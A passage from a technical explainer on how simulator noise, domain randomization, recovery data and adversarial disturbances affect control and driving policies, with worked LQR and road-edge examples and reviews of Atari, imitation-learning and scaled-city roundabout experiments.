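With a variance of 0.5 on b and none on a, p is 2 and K falls to 0.5. Large commands now add more randomness, so the best policy corrects the error gently over several steps. With a variance of 0.5 on a and none on b, p is 3.56 and K rises to 0.781. The remaining error now adds the randomness, so the best policy removes it quickly. A variance of 0.5 is so large that, if the noise in b were Gaussian, about 8% of commands would push the car the wrong way. Smaller variances change K in the same directions, but by less.

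For fixed a and b, the total cost of a gain per unit of squared initial error is

(1 + K²) / (1 − (a − b · K)²),

provided that a − b · K lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the error never dies out and the cost is infinite. In the clean system, the three gains cost 1.62, 1.67 and 1.69, so training with noise in b costs about 3% and training with noise in a about 4.5%. The differences are much larger when the real car doesn't match the simulator:

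| Real system | K = 0.5 (noise in b) | K = 0.618 (no noise) | K = 0.781 (noise in a) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1.67 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| a = 1, b = 3 | 1.67 | 5.11 | infinite | 1.10 |
| a = 1, b = 0.7 | 2.16 | 2.04 | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| a = 1.5, b = 1 | infinite | 6.22 | 3.33 | 2.63 |

If the real car responds three times as strongly as the simulated one, the policy trained without noise (gain 0.618) overshoots the line by 85% of the error at every step. The policy trained with noise in b (gain 0.5) overshoots by only 50%, which cuts the control cost by two thirds. The policy trained with noise in a is worse than not steering at all, because its overshoot grows by a third at each step. If errors grow by themselves, as in the last row, training with noise in a helps instead, and the policy trained with noise in b never brings the car back to the line.

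Adding noise to the right part of the simulator doesn't help against every error in that part. The small car that Lambertenghi and colleagues drove had steering about 30% weaker than its digital twin's, which corresponds roughly to b = 0.7. Noise in the steering response makes control gentler, but this car needs stronger control, so the cost is 6% higher than without noise.

Gravell and colleagues prove that a controller that tolerates noise changing at every step also tolerates some constant model error. Suppose the controlled system multiplies a single deviation by c + δ at each step, where δ is noise with variance α. If the average squared deviation shrinks to zero, then the noise-free system remains stable when c changes permanently by any amount up to √(c² + α) − |c|, which is zero when α = 0. For the gain of 0.781, c is 0.219 and α is 0.5, so the guarantee covers any change in a of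 up to 0.52. This is conservative, because the real limit for an increase in a is 0.78.

A simulator with this kind of noise has a best policy only if the noise stays below a limit. In this example, if the variance of *a* reaches 1, every gain has infinite cost, because even a policy that cancels the whole expected error leaves a random remainder that does not shrink on average.

### Driving near a road edge

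Certainty equivalence also needs a quadratic cost, and driving costs are rarely quadratic. A car 10 centimetres from a barrier incurs no penalty, but moving 11 centimetres towards it ends the run. The fastest line in racing often runs along the limit of the track, which gives policies a reason to drive near such edges.

Suppose a policy chooses its margin m, the distance it keeps from the edge, which must be zero or more. It gains 1 point for each metre closer it drives and loses 100 points if it crosses the edge. In a deterministic simulator the best margin is zero, because the car goes exactly where the policy sends it and never crosses by accident. A larger penalty would not change the best margin.

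Now let the car's sideways position have a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The expected cost is

m + 100 · P(error > m).

At the best margin, the cost of a little more room equals the reduction in expected crash cost, which gives

(100 / σ) · φ(m / σ) = 1,

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 0.2 metres, the best margin is about 0.65 metres, and the car still crosses on about 0.06% of passes. If σ is 0.4 metres, the best margin is about 1.21 metres. These are the expected costs when each policy meets a different level of noise on the road:

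| Margin | Real σ = 0 | Real σ = 0.2 m | Real σ = 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (trained without noise) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.65 m (trained with σ = 0.2 m) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 5.8 |
| 1.21 m (trained with σ = 0.4 m) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Underestimating the noise is much worse than overestimating it. A policy trained for 0.2 metres of noise but used with 0.4 crosses the edge on about 5% of passes, and its loss is 4.5 points above the lowest possible. The opposite mistake adds only half a point. The difference comes from the large penalty for crossing the edge, so it applies to hitting barriers and other cars but not to small losses such as a slightly longer lap.

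For a designer who wants a more careful policy, increasing the noise is more effective than increasing the penalty. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 points widens the best margin only from 0.65 to 0.78 metres, whereas doubling the noise nearly doubles the margin.

The margin a policy learns from additive noise also gives some protection against a constant bias, as long as the bias is smaller than the margin. If the real car pulls 0.4 metres towards the edge and has no other error, a margin of 0.65 metres is enough. If it also has the random error of 0.2 metres, it crosses the edge on about 10% of passes.

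### Gradient learning with multiplicative noise

Reinforcement learning usually changes the policy in small steps in the direction that lowers the cost, a method called policy gradient, instead of solving the equation for p. In general, such a search can stop in a dip that isn't the lowest point, and the cost of an LQR policy isn't a simple bowl shape that would rule this out. Maryam Fazel and colleagues showed in 2018 that policy gradient still finds the best gain in the deterministic case, and Gravell and colleagues extended the result to multiplicative noise.

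Their proof rests on a property called gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ constant × (slope of C at K)²,

where C(K) is the cost of gain K and K* is the best gain. Wherever the slope is zero, the left side must be zero too, so the only flat point is the best policy. The theorem covers the ordinary gradient and two refined versions. Each converges to the best gain if the steps are small enough and the search begins with a gain under which the average squared error dies out. The excess cost shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step.

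Noise reduces the fraction of the remaining excess cost that each step is guaranteed to remove. In the scalar example, the fastest version is guaranteed to remove at least 85% per step without noise, but only 45% with a variance of 0.5 on a. A second theorem covers learning from simulated runs instead of formulas, provided that the noise is bounded. In one two-state example, estimating the gradient to within 10% took 100 million runs with noise and 500,000 without.

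Gravell and colleagues also show what can happen if the designer ignores multiplicative noise. They modelled an active vehicle suspension with four states and one command, and ran policy gradient once with the noise and once without it. Each search started from a gain whose cost under noise was about ten times the optimum, and they evaluated every intermediate gain on the noisy system. After about ten steps, the search that ignored the noise reached gains that made the noisy system unstable and its cost infinite, even though further optimization was still improving the controller in the noise-free simulator. The noise variances were only 0.017 on the state and 0.035 on the command.

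### Parameters that stay fixed for an episode

Parameter randomization uses the same random numbers but redraws them less often, which can reverse the effect on the best policy. Suppose b is 0.29 or 1.71 with equal probability, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If the simulator redraws b at every step, the best gain is 0.5, as before. If it draws b once per episode, the best gain is about 0.65, slightly higher than without noise. A car with b = 0.29 takes many steps to return to its line, and stronger control shortens its recovery. There is also less reason to avoid large commands, because they no longer add randomness from step to step.

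Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, draw the same distinction. They describe the robustness that Gravell and colleagues obtain as mainly robustness on average, because independent draws do not represent an uncertain constant. Their own problem is to find the one gain with the lowest average cost over a distribution of systems:

J_DR(K) = E[ J(K, θ) ],

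where θ contains the system's constants and J(K, θ) is the cost of gain K on that system. In practice, they draw M systems and minimize the average over those.

This is harder than the problem with per-step noise. A single system's cost is flat only at its optimum, but when the cost is averaged over several systems, their slopes can cancel where none of them is at its own optimum. The earlier proof does not rule out a flat point that isn't the optimum of the average cost. Fujinami and colleagues prove that policy gradient still finds the best gain for the M systems if the systems are similar enough, but the condition is so strict that in the scalar example it allows b to vary by only roughly a ten-millionth.

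Three papers from 2026 extend the theory. Nguyen-Le and Matni draw new systems at every gradient step, as most robotics projects do, instead of reusing one fixed sample. They prove that with large enough batches, the search has a high probability of getting as close to the best average cost as the designer wishes. The proof also requires the systems to be nearly identical, a condition they call very restrictive. Their experiment went far beyond that condition by balancing a pole on a cart with pole lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. In 1,000 trials with eight systems per step, fresh draws gave lower costs and more consistent controllers than a fixed set of eight, but took 22% more computing time.

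Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, replace the gradient step with an update that calculates the cost of the current gain on each sampled system, solves for an improved gain, and moves only part of the way towards it. They prove that a small enough move keeps every sampled system stable and lowers the average cost. To prove that the method converges to the best gain at a steady rate, they have to assume gradient domination for the average cost, which is the property in doubt.

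Sometimes no fixed gain works. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with b = 1 and a equal to either 1.1 or −1.1. A gain that stabilizes one version makes the other worse. Yet the command u(t) = −0.21 · x(t−1), which responds to the previous error, stabilizes both. Without control, either version multiplies the error by 1.21 over two steps, so the unknown sign matters less to a policy that uses the previous error. With an inverted pendulum whose mass and length each varied tenfold, the paper's policy search succeeded only once the policy used the five most recent states.

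Memory doesn't always make a linear controller sufficient. Suppose a is 1 and b is either 1.1 or −1.1, but it is unknown which, so the steering may be reversed. According to the paper, no linear controller can stabilize both versions, with or without memory. A nonlinear policy might first make a small test movement and observe which way the car goes.

### Why a good average can include failures

Minimizing the average penalty does not limit the penalty for any particular vehicle. In the road-edge example, suppose that 99% of simulated cars follow their line exactly and 1% drift 2 metres to the side. A 2-metre margin would protect every car but add a penalty of 2 points per pass. With no margin, every drifting car crashes and receives 100 points, but this adds only 0.01 × 100 = 1 point to the average. The best policy under the designer's objective is therefore to keep no margin and let every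 drifting car crash.

In the LQR setting, the average is stricter because an unstable system has infinite cost. If the gain fails to stabilize any nonzero share of the distribution, the average is infinite. This protection applies only to the exact average, but a computer averages over a sample. Suppose 1% of cars have b = 3.5, for which a gain of 0.618 is unstable. A fixed sample of 50 systems has a 61% chance of containing none of them. Even the sampled systems get only a weak guarantee, because the cost of one system can be up to M times the average across M systems, as Fujinami and colleagues note in their 2025 work on policy gradient.

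*Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) addresses the unsampled systems. Its method still minimizes an average over samples, but it accepts a gain only after checking stability for the entire range of possible parameters. It divides that range into cells and checks each one separately, because a single check for the whole range can reject stable gains. The paper gives the example of a two-state system that is stable for every fixed value of its one uncertain parameter. No single check of this kind can confirm that stability, because it would also have to cover a parameter that jumps between its two extremes at every step, which makes the error grow by about 30% every two steps. Four separate checks, each covering one part of the range, do confirm it.

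The traditional alternative in control theory is worst-case design, which minimizes the cost on the least favourable system in the range. In a 2025 paper on sample efficiency, Fujinami and colleagues compared it with average-cost design and with treating the estimated model as exact. They fitted a three-state linear model to data from increasing numbers of experiments, designed a controller by each method, and repeated the comparison with 500 random seeds. With little data, both average-cost and worst-case design stabilized the real system sooner than treating the estimate as exact did. With more data, average-cost design improved faster than worst-case design and eventually matched the controller designed as if the estimate were exact.

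For average-cost design, they narrowed the range of random parameters as they collected more data. Their upper bound on the excess cost contains a term proportional to the variance of that range, so keeping the range wide after measurements have identified the parameters can worsen performance for no benefit. Their analysis also assumes that the real system is one of the linear models under consideration. They don't establish what randomization achieves when it isn't, as with a real car whose tyres behave in a way that no simulator setting can reproduce.

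## How noise changes what the learner experiences

The calculations so far assumed that training always finds the best policy for its simulator. Real training runs end after a limited number of episodes, and the resulting policy depends on which situations the learner encountered. Noise can therefore affect the learned policy even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. In the LQR example with additive noise, the best gain is 0.618 at every noise level, but a learner estimating it from experience may get closer to it in one simulator than in another.

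With perfect training, a policy trained in a noisy simulator would perform at least as well there as any policy trained elsewhere. If a policy trained without noise performs better in that simulator, the noise must have interfered with learning.

### Memorized command sequences

With deterministic physics and a fixed starting position, a learner can succeed by finding one good sequence of commands and repeating it, whatever it observes. The clearest evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for comparing learning algorithms. Almost all of its games were originally deterministic.

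*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tests an algorithm called the Brute, which recognizes a situation only by the exact history that led to it and mostly repeats the best run found so far. The paper compares it with DQN, a standard learner that uses a neural network to choose actions from the screen image. Both algorithms played the original games and a version with "sticky actions", in which the game ignores the new command with a probability of 25% at each step and repeats the previous one. These are average scores:

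| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Each algorithm trained and played under the same conditions, so the Brute's collapse shows that it cannot learn in a noisy game, where exact histories rarely recur. A 2015 comparison by Hausknecht and Stone, which the same paper reproduces, is more relevant to transfer. They tested two versions of one learner on 61 games. The version trained without randomness did much worse once the games became mildly random. The version trained with random perturbations scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust to several kinds of randomness.

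Varying only the starting position does less to prevent memorization, because the physics after the start stay deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that methods like the Brute still perform well with random starts, but those starts came from a short list. A driving simulator that draws the starting position from a continuous range is harder to memorize.

A memorized lap fails quickly on a noisy track. Suppose a car replays a 60-second sequence of commands while independent noise of 0.5 m/s² disturbs its acceleration every 0.1 seconds. By the end of the lap, its speed is typically off by 1.2 m/s and its position along the track by about 42 metres, so it would brake for corners in the wrong places.

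### Off-course states and a smoother objective

Most driving policies observe the car's state, so they don't replay a fixed list of commands, but they can do something similar by learning the right command only for the states along one path. In the LQR example, a car that starts 1 metre from its line and uses the best gain is within 1 centimetre of the line after five steps, so the rest of a noise-free episode contains almost no information about how to correct an error. With random pushes of 0.5 metres, the same car is typically about 0.54 metres from its line, and the learner sees the effect of a correction at nearly every step.

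Noise can also smooth abrupt changes in the objective. In the road-edge example, the expected cost was m + 100 · P(error > m), where m is the margin. Now let an untrained policy aim beyond the edge, so that m can be negative. In the deterministic simulator, the chance of crossing jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge and is constant everywhere else, which leaves a slope of 1 on both sides. A policy that aims 30 centimetres beyond the edge crashes every time, yet the slope favours aiming even further out. With Gaussian noise, the slope becomes

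1 − (100 / σ) · φ(m / σ).

If σ is 0.2 metres, the slope at m = −0.3 is about −64, so a small move towards the road lowers the cost sharply. But a policy that aims more than 0.65 metres beyond the edge still gets the wrong direction, and doubling σ extends that limit only to 1.21 metres.

### What noise costs the learner

In a deterministic simulator, one pass with each margin is enough to show that 0.65 metres gives a lower penalty than 0.75 metres. With noise of 0.2 metres, the penalty for the 0.65-metre margin is still lower, but only by 0.05 points on average, and a single crash adds 100 points. The learner needs about 10,000 passes with each margin before the difference is twice its standard error. Gravell and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated gradients under multiplicative noise.

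Noise can also end episodes before the learner has seen anything useful. Suppose a learner early in training needs 200 steps to reach the far side of a junction, where most of the reward is. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step, it gets there in 13% of episodes. If noise raises that chance to 3%, it gets there in 0.2% of episodes, about 60 times less often. Learning was also slower with noise in the simulated roundabout experiments covered below.

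In Atari games, the effect of sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, depends on the algorithm. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a reinforcement learning framework, reports that they usually lowered the scores of two learners, although one improved at Space Invaders, and the better learner stayed ahead. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) found a slight drop in average scores and attributes it to corrupted labels. Part of that system learns to infer from successive screens which action the player took, using the recorded actions as labels, but with sticky actions the game sometimes carries out a different action from the one recorded. A driving policy trained with command noise could have the same problem if any part of it learns from recorded commands.

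### Exploration noise and simulator noise

The learner's own exploration is a second source of noise. If μ(s) is the command the policy currently prefers, e is its exploration noise and w is noise in the simulator, the car carries out

a′ = μ(s) + e + w.

The car responds to exploration noise and simulator noise in the same way, so exploration provides some of the same benefits. It takes the learner off course and smooths the objective, even in a deterministic simulator. This may partly explain why sticky actions made so little difference to DQN, which explores by sometimes choosing an action at random.

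The learner has access to the exploration noise it adds to its own commands, but usually not to the random disturbances the simulator adds. If exploration noise produces an unusually sharp turn and the return is high, the learner can make sharp turns more likely. If a simulated gust caused the turn, the learner credits the return to the command it sent, and only averaging over many attempts removes this error.

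The learner can also reduce its exploration noise, e. In the road-edge example, exploration noise of 0.2 metres makes a margin of 0.65 metres worthwhile during training. If the learner reduces that noise to 0.02 metres, the best margin shrinks to about 0.08 metres. It cannot reduce the simulator noise, w, so a margin learned from that noise lasts until the end of training.

Some algorithms ignore the risk from exploration altogether. Q-learning and SARSA both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate a fraction α towards a new target:

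- Q-learning: target = r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- SARSA: target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the learner takes next

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If the learner's next action is an exploratory swerve towards a barrier, the SARSA target falls, but the Q-learning target doesn't, because it uses the value of the best action in s′. A gust changes s′ itself, so it affects both targets.

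Engineers usually switch exploration off when they deploy a policy. Atari research is a partial exception. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that policies with a few random actions tend to score better in Atari games, and that published results often include these actions.

### The Indoor-Training Effect

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared training with and without noise when the test was noisy. The name comes from an analogy with a tennis player who practises indoors, without wind, before an outdoor match. The researchers built small grid versions of three Atari games and varied the layouts, noise and opponents' behaviour to produce 60 variants: 33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout.

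The games are small enough for a computer to list every state and the probability p of moving from state i to state j after a given action. The researchers added a random number δ to each entry and rescaled the results so that they summed to 1:

new probability = (N · p + δ) / (N + sum of all δ),

where N is the number of states. They drew the δ values before each game from N(0, 0.1) for low noise and N(0, 0.5) for high noise. PacMan might then move right and land in a position that no legal move could reach. If the second number is a standard deviation and negative entries count as zero, about 4% of moves end in an arbitrary state with low noise and 17% with high noise.

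One group of agents trained in the noisy game and the other in the original game, and both played their test games in the noisy one. The agents learned with Q-learning or SARSA, and each algorithm was tried with two methods of exploration. One takes a random action with a fixed probability, and the other chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and played 10 test games after every 10 episodes. The researchers averaged the results over 500 agents per condition.

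On the hardest PacMan grid, the agents trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both exploration methods. They also scored higher on other PacMan grids, and they matched or beat the noise-trained agents in Pong and Breakout. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents per condition, even a small difference can be significant.

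The effect also appeared when the opponents changed instead of noise being added to the table. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. There was a similar but smaller advantage in Pong with different paddle behaviours. An additional test with DQN agreed with the main results, but it covered only PacMan and used 50 agents per condition.

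Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation in how much the two agents' exploration differed. They calculated the percentage of state-action combinations tried by either agent that only one of them had tried. The agent trained without noise tended to do as well or better when this percentage was low. The noise-trained agent tended to do better when it was high, as on some PacMan grids, presumably because the other agent had never practised some of the situations that noise creates.

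The paper reports correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between the percentage and the reward gap, which it defines as the score of the agent trained without noise minus the score of the agent trained with it. If this explanation is right, the correlations should be negative, so either the sign or the definition is probably a mistake. The group averages do differ in the predicted direction.

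Similar exploration also explains why the agent trained without noise does no worse, but not why it does better. For that, the noise must make learning worse, and the update rule suggests how. With the study's learning rate of α = 0.05, each new target moves an estimate by 5% of the difference between them, so the estimate never settles completely. If 4% of moves end in a stray jump that loses 100 points, the estimate keeps fluctuating by about 3 points however long training lasts. An unnecessary move loses only 1 point, so the agent may be unable to tell a short route from a slightly longer one. There may also be little to learn from the noise, since a player can hardly prepare for a jump to an arbitrary state. The best policy may then be much the same with and without noise, as it is for LQR with additive noise.

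For driving, this is mainly evidence that noise can harm learning enough to outweigh the advantage of training in the test conditions, and only weak evidence that engineers should train policies without noise. A gust moves a car slightly to one side, and steering can correct that, whereas the noise in these games could move PacMan anywhere. The games have a few discrete actions, while steering is continuous. Their ghosts and paddles also move at random, so even the agents trained without added noise met varied situations and couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence. A policy that trains alone on an empty deterministic track doesn't get that variety and can memorize a sequence. Bono and colleagues suggest that the effect could be useful in robotics, but acknowledge that they tested only games.

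### Compounding error in imitation learning

Missing off-course states are also a problem in imitation learning. Behaviour cloning, its simplest form, trains a network to reproduce an expert's command for each recorded observation. A good driver stays close to the centre of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car near the edge. When the clone makes a small steering error, it reaches a position that is rare in the recordings, where its next command is likely to be worse, a problem known as compounding error.

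In the LQR example, suppose the expert uses a gain of 0.618 but stays exactly on the line throughout the recording. Every recorded error and command is then zero, so any gain fits the data perfectly. The clone might learn a gain of −0.2, which steers slightly the wrong way. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.2, so an error of 1 centimetre grows to almost a metre in 25 steps. If random pushes disturb the car during recording, the data contain errors of about half a metre, each paired with the expert's correction, so the gain is easy to estimate.

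Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse the effect of adding noise to the expert's commands during recording, for general smooth dynamics. If the system is unstable without control, in some cases every algorithm that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations has an error that grows exponentially with the length of the run. They prove that with command noise, the error grows at most in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that the expert recovers from disturbances and that the noise stays below a certain limit.

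Simple random noise is enough because the clone's errors also enter through the commands. Noise in the commands pushes the system furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest, so the expert demonstrates the most important corrections most often.

The recording has to contain the expert's command before noise is added, or the clone will learn to reproduce the noise. In an experiment with a simulated running robot, cloning the noisy commands ruined performance at a noise level where cloning the clean ones improved it. Some runs should also be free of noise. In a nonlinear system, disturbed runs differ on average from normal ones, so a clone trained only on disturbed runs may be less accurate on the normal path.

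According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a poor choice of noise level or of the share of clean runs makes the clone worse. The paper also notes that when the expert's commands depend on earlier events, as a human driver's often do, the recorded history contains traces of the injected noise, which can hide what the expert intended.

### Recovery data for driving

Driving researchers noticed compounding error early. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports that Pomerleau's neural-network car would steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover. One early remedy was to mount extra cameras to the left and right of the main one and label their images with the steering correction the car would need if it had drifted to that side.

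Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, found that extra cameras didn't make their policy robust enough. They therefore also added noise to the steering while an expert drove, and trained the policy on the expert's response alone. In one recorded example, the car drifts to the right for about a second, and the driver then steers back over the next second and a half. They used noise that persists because they wanted to imitate gradual drift. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives a formula for this kind of disturbance:

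added steering = ± 0.15 · max(0, 1 − |2(t − t₀)/τ − 1|).

Each disturbance rises steadily to a peak of 0.15 and falls back to zero after 0.5 to 2 seconds. Its direction is random, and a new disturbance begins with a probability of 10% in each second of driving.

*Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) added noise to about 20% of 28 hours of simulated driving and moved the resulting policy to a 1:5-scale truck without further training. The policy also used a simplified map of the road, and a separate controller handled the steering, so the successful transfer doesn't show how much the noise contributed.

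Laskey and colleagues choose the noise automatically. They measure how the current clone's commands differ from the expert's and match the size and direction of the noise to those differences. In a task where a robot reaches for objects in clutter, this improved performance by 62% on average over behaviour cloning. Their analysis implies that a clone that already copies the expert perfectly gains nothing from noise.

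*ChauffeurNet* (2018) creates recovery examples without disturbing a real car. It takes recorded trajectories, shifts the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, changes its heading by up to 60 degrees, and fits a smooth path back to the original route. In 20 simulated situations, several versions of the model started off-centre before a curve. The version trained without these examples never recovered. Every version trained with them recovered in at least half of the situations, and two that also used extra training objectives recovered in all 20.

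More recent systems often let the policy make mistakes in a simulator and then train it on the correct responses. DAgger, the standard algorithm of this kind, runs the learner, collects the action an expert would have taken in each state the learner reached, and trains the learner on those actions. The off-course states come from the learner's own errors, so the designer doesn't have to guess a noise distribution.

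Goff and colleagues compared this approach with plain imitation for their driver-assistance policy. The corrections came from a model that was given the human driver's position a few seconds later and predicted a path back to it. In simulated tests of returning to a good position in the lane, the plain imitation policy passed 5 of 24, while both policies trained on their own mistakes passed all 24. Yet the plain imitation policy predicted recorded human trajectories slightly better, with an average error of 0.361 compared with 0.369 and 0.394. *ChauffeurNet* found the same reversal, so a policy that predicts recorded data more accurately can still drive worse. Both policies trained on their own mistakes later steered real cars on more than 40,000 trips each, but there are no road results for the plain imitation policy.

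In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real street scenes. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6, DAgger scored 30.1, and a version of DAgger in which copies of the policy drove all the cars scored 33.2. The cloned policy stopped improving after about 100 million simulation steps. They attribute this to the fact that it was never trained on the results of its own driving. In one example, a car starts close to the edge of the road. The policy trained with copies of itself slows down and steers back into the lane, while a policy cloned from human driving turns too little and leaves the road.

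From recovery examples, a policy learns corrections that suit the car used to generate them. Even a clone that has learned the expert's gain perfectly will overshoot on a car that responds much more strongly to the same commands. Goff and colleagues therefore also vary how the simulated vehicle responds to commands while the policy practises its recoveries.

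## Random and adversarial perturbations in the roundabout experiments

In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) trained one traffic policy with noise and one without, then ran both on small physical cars. Some of these researchers later used adversarial training on the same testbed, with a second learner choosing the perturbations that most reduce the policy's performance.

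### The simulated roundabout

Jang and colleagues modelled a single-lane roundabout in SUMO, with entrances to the north and west. Four vehicles arrived from the west and three from the north. Both groups left by the western exit, so their routes overlapped. A learned policy controlled the leading vehicle of each group, and the other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that imitates a human driver:

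acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²].

Here a is a comfortable acceleration, v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ is the driver's desired speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and s* is the driver's desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing.

If all seven vehicles follow this formula, the northern ones cut in front of the western group and hold it up. Both learned policies did better in simulation by having the western leader slow down early, let the northern group through, and then accelerate. Traffic engineers call this ramp metering and normally do it with traffic lights. The reward had no term for metering; it favoured speeds close to the maximum and penalized vehicles that stood still or crawled. Without those penalties, the policy learned to block one entrance completely, because vehicles that had not yet entered the simulation did not count towards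 the reward.

One neural network controlled both leaders. Once per simulated second, it received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the lengths of the queues, and returned two accelerations between −1 and 1 m/s². For the noisy condition, the researchers added an independent Gaussian error to every input and output. Its standard deviation was 0.1 on the network's normalized scale, which corresponds to very different physical amounts:

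| Quantity | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| Commanded acceleration | 0.1 m/s² |
| Speeds | 1.5 m/s |
| Leaders' positions, and the gaps in front of and behind them | up to 44.3 m |
| Other vehicles' distances from the entrances | 7.4 m (north), 8.7 m (west) |
| Queue lengths | 1.6 vehicles (north), 1.9 (west) |

The command noise was mild, changing a vehicle's speed by about 0.45 m/s (0.1 × √20) over 20 seconds, when the speed limit was 15 m/s. The observation noise was severe, since an error of 44 metres can put a car on the wrong side of the roundabout. Jang and colleagues expected that much uncertainty to produce a cautious policy. The policy trained with noise learned more slowly and did much worse early in training, but its final reward was almost identical to that of the policy trained without noise.

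### Transfer to the scaled city

The physical tests took place in the University of Delaware's Scaled Smart City, a 1:25 model town. Overhead cameras located each car to within a millimetre. A central computer fed these positions to the network, converted the network's accelerations into target speeds, and sent those speeds to the cars. Neither policy received any further training. No people drove in any condition, and in the baseline all the cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

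| Controller of the leading cars | Average speed | Average time | Maximum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (baseline) | 0.26 m/s | 15.71 s | 23.99 s |
| Policy trained without noise | 0.22 m/s | 15.68 s | 20.62 s |
| Policy trained with noise | 0.23 m/s | 14.81 s | 18.68 s |

The noise-trained policy cut the average time by nearly 6% and the maximum by 22%. The noise-free policy left the average unchanged and cut the maximum by 14%. Average speed fell in both cases, which can happen even with shorter times if travel times become more equal. For example, if two cars cover 4 metres in 10 and 20 seconds, they average 15 seconds and 0.3 m/s. If both take 14.5 seconds, the average time falls, but so does the average speed, to 0.28 m/s.

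The policies differed more in their behaviour than in their times. The noise-trained policy metered the traffic consistently and drove without incident. The noise-free policy had collisions, some of which led to pile-ups. It also mistimed merges, so that the northern group cut the western one in half, and sometimes slowed the western group so much that average travel time rose. These problems had not been apparent from the simulated rewards.

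### Other explanations for the result

The times in the table come from three trials for each learned policy and a single baseline trial, with no measure of spread. A difference of 0.87 seconds between two averages of three trials could easily be due to chance. The collisions are better evidence, but Jang and colleagues don't report how many there were.

The study also compares only two training runs, a problem that more trials would not have solved. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from the same settings when the random seed changes, so the noise-free run may have been unlucky. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to train and test several policies in each condition.

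Even the noise-free simulator included some randomness. In both conditions, the simulated human drivers had random errors of 0.1 m/s² in their accelerations, and their preferred speeds varied by 20%. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding noise to the policy's own observations and commands when the traffic is already noisy. The physical tests varied less than the training because the cars started from the same line-up each time. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that these tests were mostly deterministic.

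They also acknowledge that they didn't separate observation noise from command noise. Their first explanation for the successful transfer is that a policy that has learned to cope with noisy accelerations treats delay, friction and mass as more noise. This is hard to accept in full, because those errors, unlike independent noise, have a consistent direction. Their second explanation is more convincing. Noisy observations cover a wider range of inputs, so the inputs from the real roundabout are less likely to fall outside what the network has seen. The noise-free policy had plenty of opportunity to specialize, because it trained on groups of the same size arriving at regular intervals. A third suggestion, that the policy learned to filter sensor noise, can't have mattered much with cameras this accurate, although speeds calculated from successive positions would still have been somewhat noisy.

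### Training against an adversary

Jang and colleagues ended by asking whether adversarial noise would work better. The method they had in mind comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, who train two policies in the same simulator. The protagonist μ does the task. The adversary ν observes the same state and applies disturbances, and its reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. The protagonist trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against a fixed protagonist, and so on. The objectives differ as follows:

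- random noise: find the μ that maximizes E[return], where the noise has a fixed distribution
- adversary: find the μ that maximizes the smallest E[return] any permitted ν can cause

Pinto and colleagues treat modelling errors as extra forces that depend on the system's state. An adversary that observes the state can imitate these forces, but independent noise can't. In their pole-balancing task, the adversary learned to push a tilted pole in the direction it was already falling.

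The LQR example, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with u = −K · x, shows how this changes the best policy. Under independent noise, the best gain was 0.618. Now let an adversary choose w, up to a limit W. For gains up to 1, its best strategy is to push away from the line at every step, and the error settles at W / K, where the correction balances the push. The cost per step is then

x² + u² = W² · (1 / K² + 1),

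which falls as K increases. Above K = 1 the car overshoots, and the adversary can exploit that by alternating its pushes, so the best gain is 1. In a clean simulator, this gain costs 2 instead of 1.62, or 24% more.

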